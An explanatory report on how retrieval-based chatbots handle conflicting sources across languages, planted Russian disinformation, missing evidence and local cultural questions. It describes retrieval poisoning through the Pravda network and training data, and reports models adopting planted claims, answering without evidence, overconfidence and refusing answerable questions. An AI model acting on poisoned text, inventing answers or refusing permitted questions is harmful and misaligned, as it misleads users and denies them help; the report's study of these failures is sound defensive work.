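If passages in two languages contradict each other, models mostly follow the one in the user's language. For *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected facts from the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions of Wikipedia that were missing from the English edition and newer than each model's training cutoff. They then had a language model add a conflicting version, such as one with a different date or name, to the English page. Eight models received both pages and the same question, either in English or in the other language.

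The models gave the original fact more often when asked in the language of the page that contained it, by an average of 55.7 percentage points. The researchers then swapped the pages so that the English one had the original fact. GPT-5.5 gave that fact for 76.5% of the questions in English and 20.4% of the same questions in the other languages.

The conflict caused most of this difference. When the English page merely lacked the fact, the five larger models did about equally well in both languages, while the three small open ones did 12 to 18 points worse in English.

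Two users can therefore get opposite answers from identical evidence, with no sign that the sources disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that models given contradictory passages in two languages were more likely to choose the true one if they could already answer the question correctly in the language it was asked in. Regional models often lack the knowledge to do so.

A preference for pages in the user's language does little harm when those pages are better, as they may well be for a question about a Korean election, but it is a serious weakness when they are unchecked translations.

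### Why smaller languages may be more exposed

A false claim in English about a major event appears alongside dozens of accurate reports, but in a smaller language the same claim may be the only text the search finds. Researchers call a topic with little reliable material online a data void.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this explanation. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation. Links to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, appeared almost only in answers about narrow claims that mainstream media had not covered. All the prompts were in English, so the study doesn't measure the risk in other languages. But a language with few newsrooms probably has more of these gaps in coverage.

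One publisher can fill gaps in many languages at once. The Pravda network has targeted more than eighty countries and regions and relies heavily on machine translation, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Some Wikipedia articles link to it, so its claims can also reach a system that treats Wikipedia as reliable. DFRLab's audit *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training. A model could then retrieve a false claim that it had also learned in training.

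Even where good local journalism exists, the search may not use it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions from same-day BBC news. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five regional services. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

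Wikipedia can be unreliable in small languages. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained such text in the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source for a small language, so translation systems learn from these pages and may repeat their mistakes.

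Machine-written text is much less of a problem if people check it. Welsh Wikipedia editors approved about 1,000 articles produced with AI, almost all of which needed small corrections, according to the National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language*. Checking the articles took a fraction of the time needed to write them from scratch. A builder should therefore ask whether anybody reviewed a page, rather than exclude it just because translation software was used.

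### Audits of state propaganda

Several organisations have tested how often chatbots repeat or cite state propaganda. Their results range from 5% to 57%, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network (reported in Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*). The think tank Demos later tested five models in English, German and French on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU and US sanctions (described in Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The American think tank FDD (2026) asked three chatbots about the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan.

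| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Support for a false claim | 5% |
| Demos | Answers that could serve propaganda interests | 16.6% |
| Maristany de las Casas | A link to a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repetition of a false claim | 33.55% |
| FDD | "State-aligned" propaganda among the sources | 57% |

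Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. FDD ended every prompt with "Cite your sources". Its most cited "state-aligned" sources included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda, and an answer that cites a state-funded outlet doesn't necessarily repeat a falsehood.

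Companies also dispute the choice of models. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral said the raw model in the test differs from its finished product. These objections matter less for regional systems, which developers often build from raw models.

The ISD study put 300 questions to four chatbots and found that the wording of a question affected the sources in the answer. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The 11% figure is the best guide to what an ordinary user would see, but only on topics that Russian outlets cover heavily.

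Leading questions are still worth testing because real users ask them. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false premise to their news questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. A builder should report the results for neutral and leading questions separately.

The evidence on language is weaker. In the ISD study, state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each in French and German, a difference that could easily be chance. In NewsGuard's April 2026 test, reported by Euronews, Mistral's chatbot repeated falsehoods 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French.

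An audit by Policy Genome found that the language of the question affected the answers, Euronews reported. The clearest case was Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, which refused to answer the English questions. But the audit had only seven questions, so a single answer changes a model's score in one language by about 14 percentage points.

Tests in smaller languages mostly give examples of errors rather than error rates. According to EDMO NORDIS, Nordic fact-checkers used twelve prompts in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian and found that chatbots repeated Russian propaganda "in some specific cases". The argument that small languages are more exposed is therefore based mainly on their lack of reliable text, and larger audits still need to test it.

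A home-grown model doesn't necessarily resist propaganda better either. AI Directory's *Estonia benchmark ranks AI models resisting Russian propaganda* describes an Estonian benchmark that tested models in English, Estonian and Russian without web search. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. All four models tested from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, scored below 40%. The benchmark measures what a model can reject from memory, so it doesn't show how the same models would handle planted text in their search results.

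### Source lists

A system can search only approved sites, as Fanar does for recent events, or search the whole web except for blocked sites. An approved list keeps out planted sites that nobody has identified yet. A blocklist keeps small outlets but misses copies of blocked sites' articles that appear elsewhere, such as the RT article on the Azerbaijani site. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block state-attributed sources or label them with their origin and ownership, but did not test how well either would work.

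The main drawback of an approved list is lost coverage. Suppose national newspapers cover 60 of 100 questions about municipal affairs, and only small local outlets cover another 30. A list limited to national newspapers would leave those 30 without a source. If the small outlets are right 80% of the time, the list would prevent 6 wrong answers but lose 24 right ones.

Source labels carry a similar risk. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources conflict, models favour governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, and also favour popular sources. A model would probably favour a ministry's account over a village newspaper's, even if the newspaper's reporter witnessed the event.

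Labels also offer only limited protection. *DRNOISE* presented the same false claim in different kinds of document. Among the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved without the false claim, the model adopted the claim in 84.0% when it appeared in a trade publication, 82.7% when it appeared in an official-looking audit report, and 54.3% when it appeared in a hedged anonymous forum post.

Somebody also has to decide what belongs on the list. FDD classes Al Jazeera as "state-aligned", while Fanar has it as a data partner. A regional team could review local outlets by hand, publish its criteria and let excluded outlets appeal. Reviewing fifty small newspapers would take some work but avoid much of the loss of coverage.

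### Agreement between independent sources

Suppose two independent outlets are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second outlet copied the first, the chance remains 80%. Hundreds of websites that repeat one text also count as one source.

Software therefore needs to group pages that share an origin before counting them. It can look for a common owner, nearly identical wording or the same news agency credit. Translated copies are harder to find, but a multilingual embedding model can help. Grouping is worthwhile because models don't reliably compare sources themselves, as the invented web collection showed.

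Requiring two independent sources has the same drawback as a strict list, since many local events have only one reporter. A builder could require two sources for accusations, medical advice and election results, and accept one for a library's opening hours. For other local news, the answer could include a note that it relies on a single outlet.

### Showing the disagreement

Ki and colleagues argue that if the available evidence can't settle a conflict, the answer should show the conflict, whatever language the user writes in. This takes only a sentence or two, such as "The city council gives 12 deaths, while the newspaper counts 15." The reader can then check both sources.

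But this approach can make a made-up claim look like one side of a debate. Alyukov and colleagues found that four of 34 answers with links to the Pravda network used the links to support false claims. About a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". Some answers in the Demos study also treated the fake human rights group's claims as a legitimate position.

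A system should therefore show a conflict only after it has filtered out sources known to fabricate and grouped copies. If a well-known false claim is still likely to interest the user, the answer can say that it is false and cite a source that investigated it.

### Verification instructions and training

Telling the model to check its evidence requires the fewest resources of any measure, apart from the extra searches it may cause. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify raised GPT-5.4's score on the tasks with a false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two more specific instructions, which told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote these two with this kind of false document in mind, so the gain could be smaller with other kinds.

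Training on conflicting passages can have a larger effect. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki and colleagues trained three small open models to give the original fact even when the question was in the language of the altered page. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the gap between the two question languages from 63.0 to 1.5 points. Switching off eight of the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words influence the next one, needed no training but reduced the gap only to about 56 points.

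A small gap means that users get the same answer in both languages, but that answer may still be false. The training also requires someone to know which version is right. If the local page were right in every example, the model might simply learn to trust local pages, although the trained models here still had a smaller gap when the researchers swapped the pages. A regional team's training set should include conflicts where the local page is right, others where the foreign page is right, and some that the evidence can't settle, for which the model should report both versions.

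## When the retrieved text does not contain the answer

Retrieved text can be accurate and still not answer the question. A by-law may give the fine for an offence but not the deadline for an appeal, and the right response depends on why the deadline is missing.

### Three causes and how to respond

Suppose a Chilean municipality runs a chatbot that searches its by-laws and notices, and a resident asks about the fine for putting rubbish out on the wrong day.

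| Cause | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in no available source | The council has not set the fine yet | Abstain |
| The fact is in the collection, but the search missed it | The by-law uses the formal term "household waste" | Search again in other words |
| The search found only part of the answer | The passage gives the fine but not the appeal deadline | Give the fine, search for the deadline and point out what is still missing |

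The retrieved passages alone don't show whether the fact is absent from the collection or the search missed it. Another search can help distinguish these cases. Suppose the collection can answer 80 of 100 questions, and the first search finds the answer for 60 of those 80. Of the 40 failures, 20 have an answer in the collection and 20 don't, so searching again is worthwhile. If a reworded search finds 15 of the 20 missed answers, only 5 of the remaining 25 questions have an answer in the collection, and abstaining becomes the better choice.

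A second search will often do worse than that, because a badly split document or a heavy dialect can make both searches fail. If it found only 8 of the 20 answers, 12 of the remaining 32 questions would still have an answer that neither search found. The chatbot should therefore write "the by-laws I searched don't give a fine" rather than "there is no fine", and name the collection so that the resident knows where else to look.

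### Answering without evidence and refusing despite it

NoMIRACL, a 2024 benchmark by Nandan Thakur and colleagues, tests abstention in 18 languages. Native speakers judged whether the passages retrieved for each question were relevant. For one set of questions they found no relevant passage, and for the other they found at least one. This gives two error rates:

answering without evidence = questions answered / questions with no relevant passage

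refusing despite evidence = questions where the model finds no relevant passage / questions that have one

Thakur and colleagues call these the hallucination rate and the error rate. A model that always refuses to answer has a hallucination rate of 0% and an error rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone.

In the first results, GPT-4 on average answered 33.2% of questions that had no relevant passage and refused 14.9% of those that had one. At these rates, if 30 of 100 questions had no relevant passage, it would answer about 10 of those 30 and wrongly refuse about 10 of the other 70. In a later comparison, Llama 2 and Orca 2 answered more than 88% of questions that had no relevant passage. Mistral and Llama 3 did so less often, but failed to recognise relevant passages in up to 74.9% of cases. These models are now several generations old.

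GPT-4 often answered without evidence in English and French, so plenty of training text in a language doesn't prevent the problem. However, Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, found that unsupported content was more common in languages with fewer resources, especially Icelandic. Up to 60% of answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, contained unsupported content. The two results are compatible, because a model could refuse more often in a language it reads badly and also make more mistakes when it does answer. Thoresen and Smart also relied on classifiers that were trained on artificial errors and may be less accurate in smaller languages.

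Newer models do well when a single figure is missing from the text. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a figure that did not exist in a very long document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The test measures how well models avoid inventing the figure, so it doesn't show how often they refuse questions they could answer.

Realistic conversations are harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. Anthropic has released stronger models since, and the 30% figure covers all kinds of hallucination, including on questions that a better search could have answered.

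### Knowing why to refuse

A system needs to recognize both when to refuse and why, because a missing fact calls for another search, while a contradiction calls for showing both versions. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills in more than 30 models. It took questions that models could answer and altered the question or its documents in 176 ways, such as removing a chief executive's name or adding a second, conflicting revenue figure. Some changes were slight enough that a model should still answer. For the others, it had to refuse and choose the right reason from six.

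With one document, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, it did so in only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases that required it, which would look excellent on its own, but it also refused over 60% of those it should have answered. Larger models and longer reasoning did not improve refusal.

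### What counts as sufficient context

A relevant passage may still not answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite answer. They define the context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it.

If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. A model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not supply a missing fact. For example, the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient.

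An evaluator can judge sufficiency, unlike support, from the question and the passages alone, without an answer. A live system can therefore check it before writing anything. But sufficient text can still be wrong, as an outdated ministry profile would be.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of question and context, then tested automatic evaluators on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93.0% of the time with one worked example in its prompt, and 87.0% without it. Simply checking whether the known answer appeared in the text matched them 80.9% of the time, but a live system has no known answer to check for. With only 115 cases, the best evaluator's true rate could plausibly be between about 87% and 97%. A regional team would need to repeat the test in its own language.

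Joren and colleagues also gave five models the same 115 cases and sorted the answers by the human labels. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Context | Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Sufficient | GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Sufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Insufficient | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
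| Insufficient | GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Insufficient | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

All three models abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, so they partly detected that information was missing. Better retrieval would move more questions into the upper half of the table, but Gemini and GPT-4o still answered about one in seven or eight questions there incorrectly.

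On three standard English datasets, abstaining whenever the evaluator found the context insufficient would have discarded many correct answers, since the strongest models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance. Abstaining in all such cases is still reasonable for a service that promises sources, because an answer from memory gives the user nothing to check.

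### Why adding passages can reduce abstention

Like Xie and colleagues, Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text at all makes a model more confident.

Much of this drop may be appropriate. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so abstaining without documents is often wise. The retrieved documents gave sufficient context for 77.4% of those questions, so abstaining on around a fifth of them would be about right. Gemini's 40.4% rate of wrong answers when people had labelled the context insufficient is better evidence of a problem.

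The kind of passage also matters. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) measures how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving a model only that passage and recording the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining. A page about a different by-law on rubbish would probably score higher than a page about football.

The researchers then tested six open models on five English datasets, including the English part of NoMIRACL. Each model received the best five of 25 passages. The answer was among the 25 for 87% of the questions, so a perfect model would answer those and abstain on the other 13%. In one version, the researchers filled the remaining places with irrelevant passages selected by ordinary similarity, and in the other, with the least distracting ones. The table shows averages over all five datasets, so it doesn't include separate NoMIRACL rates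 for these newer models.

| Model | Wrong answers, ordinary choice | Wrong answers, least distracting | Abstentions, ordinary choice | Abstentions, least distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 3.0% | 12.1% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 4.9% | 15.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% | 13.1% |

Removing near misses therefore cut wrong answers by 40% to 68% in these models and slightly raised the share of correct answers. A live system couldn't fully copy this, because the researchers used the reference answers to decide which passages were relevant. But it could give the model fewer passages when the retrieval scores drop sharply after the first one or two.

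An obviously off-topic passage can have the opposite effect and make a model decline to answer. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tests small models on questions preceded by an unrelated English paragraph. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 80.6% of the questions, Mistral 7B on 86.0% and Qwen 2.5 3B on 99.8%. The models apparently treated the task as a reading exercise and declined because the paragraph didn't contain the answer. That is the right behaviour in a system that must answer only from its sources, but if the system may also use the model's memory, a single stray passage could suppress answers the model could have given from memory.

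### What repeated searching adds

In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Gagan Bhatia and colleagues compare searching once with searching several times. Their benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. They took questions from existing datasets, kept only the hardest where difficulty was labelled, and had GPT-4.1 turn them into short questions with a single answer. An LLM judge marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

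The table gives results for the Arabic questions without retrieval. The last column is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly, which can be calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 69% |
| ALLaM (7B) | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Fanar 1 (9B) | 34.5% | 54.1% | 11.4% | 39% |
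| Qwen3 (14B) | 16.0% | 12.5% | 71.5% | 56% |

ALLaM scored only 5.5 points below Fanar 2 on correct answers, but it gave more than twice as many wrong ones. A plain accuracy score would hide this difference. The three labels are also poorly suited to partial answers. If a question asks for two names, an answer that gives one and "I don't know" for the other counts as not attempted, just as a full "I don't know" would.

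In the single search, the system gave the model the five Qur'an verses closest to the question. In repeated searching, the model could search the whole text or one chapter, look up information about a chapter, and read a particular verse before answering. The percentages below are averages over the two languages. The Qwen3 results in all three columns are from a version with extra training on Islamic texts.

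| Model | No retrieval | Single search | Repeated searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 30.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Fanar 2 (27B) | 48.7% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

Repeated searching added 10 points to the small model's score and nearly 6 to Fanar's. Most of Fanar's gain was in English, where its score rose from 50.5% to 60.2%, while in Arabic it rose from 52.5% to 54.4%. In one example, about the start of the dawn prayer, Qwen3 confused dawn with sunrise after a single search. With repeated searching, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited verse 2:187.

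Poor first searches probably explain part of the gain. In a separate test of Qur'an retrieval, the embedding model scored only 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, and BM25 scored 0.094. The extra tools may also explain part of the gain, since the model could open a verse directly as well as search again.

Abbas and colleagues cite the work of Bhatia and colleagues as showing that repeated searching significantly reduces hallucination. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for better accuracy, because Bhatia and colleagues report the share of incorrect answers only for models without retrieval. They describe 36 questions that the model answered correctly with repeated searching but not with a single search. After the single search, it had declined to answer 24 of them and answered 12 wrongly. They don't report how many answers went from right to wrong.

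Qwen3 averaged six tool calls per question, used three times as many tokens and took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52.

More searching also can't find answers that aren't in the collection. The system searched only the Qur'an's 6,236 verses, but IslamicFaithQA includes questions on the Prophet's life, hadith and later history. A system relying only on the retrieved text should abstain on many of these. Fanar-Sadiq's 65.4% on the benchmark may partly reflect its wider collection.

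### Choosing a threshold

Many systems give each draft answer a confidence score and abstain when the score falls below a threshold. Suppose a builder tests a strict and a lenient threshold on 100 questions, and the collection contains answers to only 70 of them.

| Result | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 48 | 62 |
| Answerable: wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Answerable: refused | 20 | 2 |
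| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 3 | 15 |
| Unanswerable: refused | 27 | 15 |

In NoMIRACL's terms, the strict system answers without evidence 10% of the time and refuses despite evidence 29% of the time. The lenient system's rates are 50% and 3%. To compare them, the builder has to decide how much harm a wrong answer does:

score = correct answers − penalty × wrong answers

Refusals score zero, and every answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The strict system therefore has 48 correct and 5 wrong answers, and the lenient one has 62 correct and 21 wrong.

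| Penalty per wrong answer | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 − 2.5 = 45.5 | 62 − 10.5 = 51.5 |
| 2 | 48 − 10 = 38 | 62 − 42 = 20 |

The lenient threshold scores better at the lower penalty and the strict one at the higher. They tie at a penalty of 14/16, or 0.875, per wrong answer, because the lenient threshold adds 14 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. With no penalty, as in an ordinary accuracy test, the lenient threshold always looks better.

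The choice also depends on how many of the users' questions are unanswerable. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and the error rates stayed the same, the two systems would score almost the same at a penalty of 2, with 54.6 points for the strict one and 54.3 for the lenient one. A builder who tests with too many unanswerable questions would therefore set the threshold too high.

If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, the builder could calculate the threshold directly. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth giving when

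*p* − penalty × (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > penalty / (1 + penalty)

This gives a threshold of 1/3 for a penalty of 0.5 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2. But models' stated confidence is rarely that accurate. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, models gave more than 73% of their responses with maximum confidence, although only 40% to 69% were right. Trying several thresholds on labelled local questions is safer.

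Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict how likely an answer was to be wrong, using the language model's own confidence estimate and a label for whether the context was sufficient. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in one dataset, adding the label raised its accuracy on those answers by more than 5 points. On another dataset, the label did not help Gemma 2 27B, which got few of the questions right with or without it.

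### Training a model to abstain

Joren and colleagues had little success training a model to say "I don't know" when the retrieved text was insufficient. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. On questions that require several facts, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained without any "I don't know" examples never abstained. Learning to give short, definite answers apparently had more effect than the 400 refusals.

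Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, says models guess when the retrieved text lacks the answer because their training rewards guessing, as a multiple-choice exam does. It gives the example of a contract dispute over whether somebody gave notice in time. The retrieved contract contains no deadline, so the right answer is that the file doesn't settle the question.

Heidelberg University's talk abstract *Scaling the Right Things* describes one proposed remedy, Merlin–Arthur training, in which one helper supplies the model with evidence while another tries to mislead it. The model therefore practises on misleading context as well as good evidence, unlike in the Mistral experiment.

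Aleph Alpha said in October 2026 that its German-English model Kolibri abstains when the context does not support an answer. A model that also refused half of all answerable questions could fit that description, so a buyer should ask how often Kolibri answers without support and how often it refuses answerable questions, in each language. *OMoS-QA* (2024) would be a suitable test. It pairs German and English questions with documents from three German municipalities, and people marked the sentences that answer each question, so the test can include questions that a document does not answer.

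The number of unanswerable questions in such a test matters. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a French-English system whose developers wrote 50 test questions, 10 of them deliberately unanswerable. Even if a system refused all 10, it could still plausibly answer up to about a quarter of such questions in use. If it refused all of 60 unanswerable questions, that upper limit would fall to about 5%. A team can make more unanswerable questions by removing every passage that answers an existing question, as long as someone checks that no copy or translation of the answer remains in the collection.

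## When the question depends on local culture

Sometimes the retrieved text answers the question correctly, but for a different setting. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Japanese shopping assistant that has to recommend an envelope for condolence money. By custom, the envelope should have a *musubi-kiri* knot, but the assistant suggests a *chō-musubi*, which people use for occasions they expect to happen again. A page about gift envelopes could cause this mistake even if it is in Japanese, up to date and accurate.

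### Facts, norms and disputes

A good source can settle a question about a local fact, such as which football club is the most popular in Ethiopia.

Norms are harder because they depend on who is asking and the occasion. In Russia, a bouquet with an even number of flowers can suggest a funeral, so twelve roses are a risky birthday present. A source can establish that the convention exists, but not that every Russian cares about it. An answer should therefore name the country, region or community that follows the norm.

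Some questions have no answer that everyone accepts. Spain governs Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, and Morocco claims it. More searching won't resolve the dispute, so an answer about Ceuta's status should give both facts. Fanar-Sadiq similarly shows the rulings of different schools of law side by side.

For questions about norms, a useful passage has to match both the place and the situation. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on questions about whether a character's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. The search often returned text about the right country but a different situation, or the right situation but a different country. Having the model check each passage for relevance first helped only a little.

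### What models know without search

Chen and colleagues built MSQA to test whether a model fluent in a language also knows its speakers' culture. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, using local sources such as official websites, dictionaries and folklore pages. Each question has one short answer that does not change over time. The team reviewed any question that its three trial models usually got right, so the set is probably harder than the questions people ordinarily ask.

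The team then tested 21 models without search, five times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.1%. Gemini also marked the answers, but its marks matched human ones for 98% of a sample of 600, and it did not mark its own answers more leniently.

Here too, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For most models, only 20% to 50% of the answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right.

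Training on local text helps even very small models. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly (13.1%), compared with 3 (3.6%) for a general Qwen model of the same size. These counts are small and the models also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with a benefit from regional training.

A score for a language can hide differences between countries. The 80 Portuguese questions include some about Brazil and some about Portugal, so the Amália team couldn't tell from the overall score how well a model answers questions about Portugal. At least one reference answer is also wrong. It gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal. The correct year is 1815.

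### How the ranking treats refusals

MSQA ranks models by an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Two versions of Claude show how this scoring affects a model that often declines to answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% | 49.0 |
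| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% | 52.8 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

F = 2 × correct × correct when attempted / (correct + correct when attempted)

Opus 4.7: 2 × 39.5 × 64.5 / (39.5 + 64.5) = 49.0

Opus 4.6: 2 × 48.1 × 58.5 / (48.1 + 58.5) = 52.8

Opus 4.6 ranks above Opus 4.7 even though it gives over 50% more wrong answers. Out of every 100 questions, it attempts 21 more than Opus 4.7, getting 8.6 more right and 12.4 more wrong. It still ranks higher because an extra attempt raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For Opus 4.7, that threshold is about 25%.

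Subtracting one point for each wrong answer instead would put Opus 4.7 ahead, 17.8 to 14.0. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.7 points. A service that tells people which documents to take to a government office should probably use a penalty at least that high.

Refusals may also explain some strange results for individual languages. Opus 4.7 has an F-score of 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, while Opus 4.6 has 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai. Opus 4.7 probably declined many of the Chinese and Thai questions, but the published scores for each language don't separate refusals from errors.

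### What web search added

Chen and colleagues also gave some of the models web search results. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in the main test, so the search test probably used different questions or scoring, and only the changes within the search test are meaningful.

The test covered few models and one search pipeline. It left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, because the researchers could not connect it to that pipeline. MSQA has no questions in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, so its results may not apply to a system like Fanar.

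The researchers suggest that the gains were small because search engines index many local sources poorly and models don't always connect the retrieved text with the cultural setting of the question. They found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, or 4.7%. They could have missed some evidence, but a system that searched only English text would probably find little on these subjects.

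In a separate comparison, translating the questions into English helped about as much as searching. The score rose from 21.1 to 25.5 with translation alone, 25.9 with search alone, and 25.8 with both. Since English evidence is rare, translation may mainly help a model understand the question and use what it already knows.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) offers a way to separate a model's command of a language from its access to local knowledge by comparing general and local questions, each in English and in the local language. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 4 points lower on local ones. The model still does better in English, but the local language gives it a 6-point advantage in local knowledge. The paper found such an advantage in nearly all settings across 13 places and about 80 models, though weaker command of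 the local language often hid it.

The language of the supplied text may matter too. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), short statements about local customs helped models most when written in the native language. This is another reason to leave local passages untranslated.

### Search and stereotypes

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found larger gains from search, but also a new problem. They tested three small models that are now old, and only in English. All three could search a collection the team built from four cultural datasets, and Gemini 1.5 Flash could also use Google Search.

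To test everyday knowledge, the team used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on ten countries from the BLEnD benchmark. Search raised Gemini's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the team's own collection raised it only to 62.9%. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team and offered "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". Without search, Gemini chose Real Madrid, probably because that name is common in its training text. With search, it correctly chose "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee football club.

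In some setups, the model also answered correctly using the team's own collection, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. A general passage about sport in Ethiopia may have been enough to steer the model away from foreign teams, but a citation to that passage would not have supported the answer.

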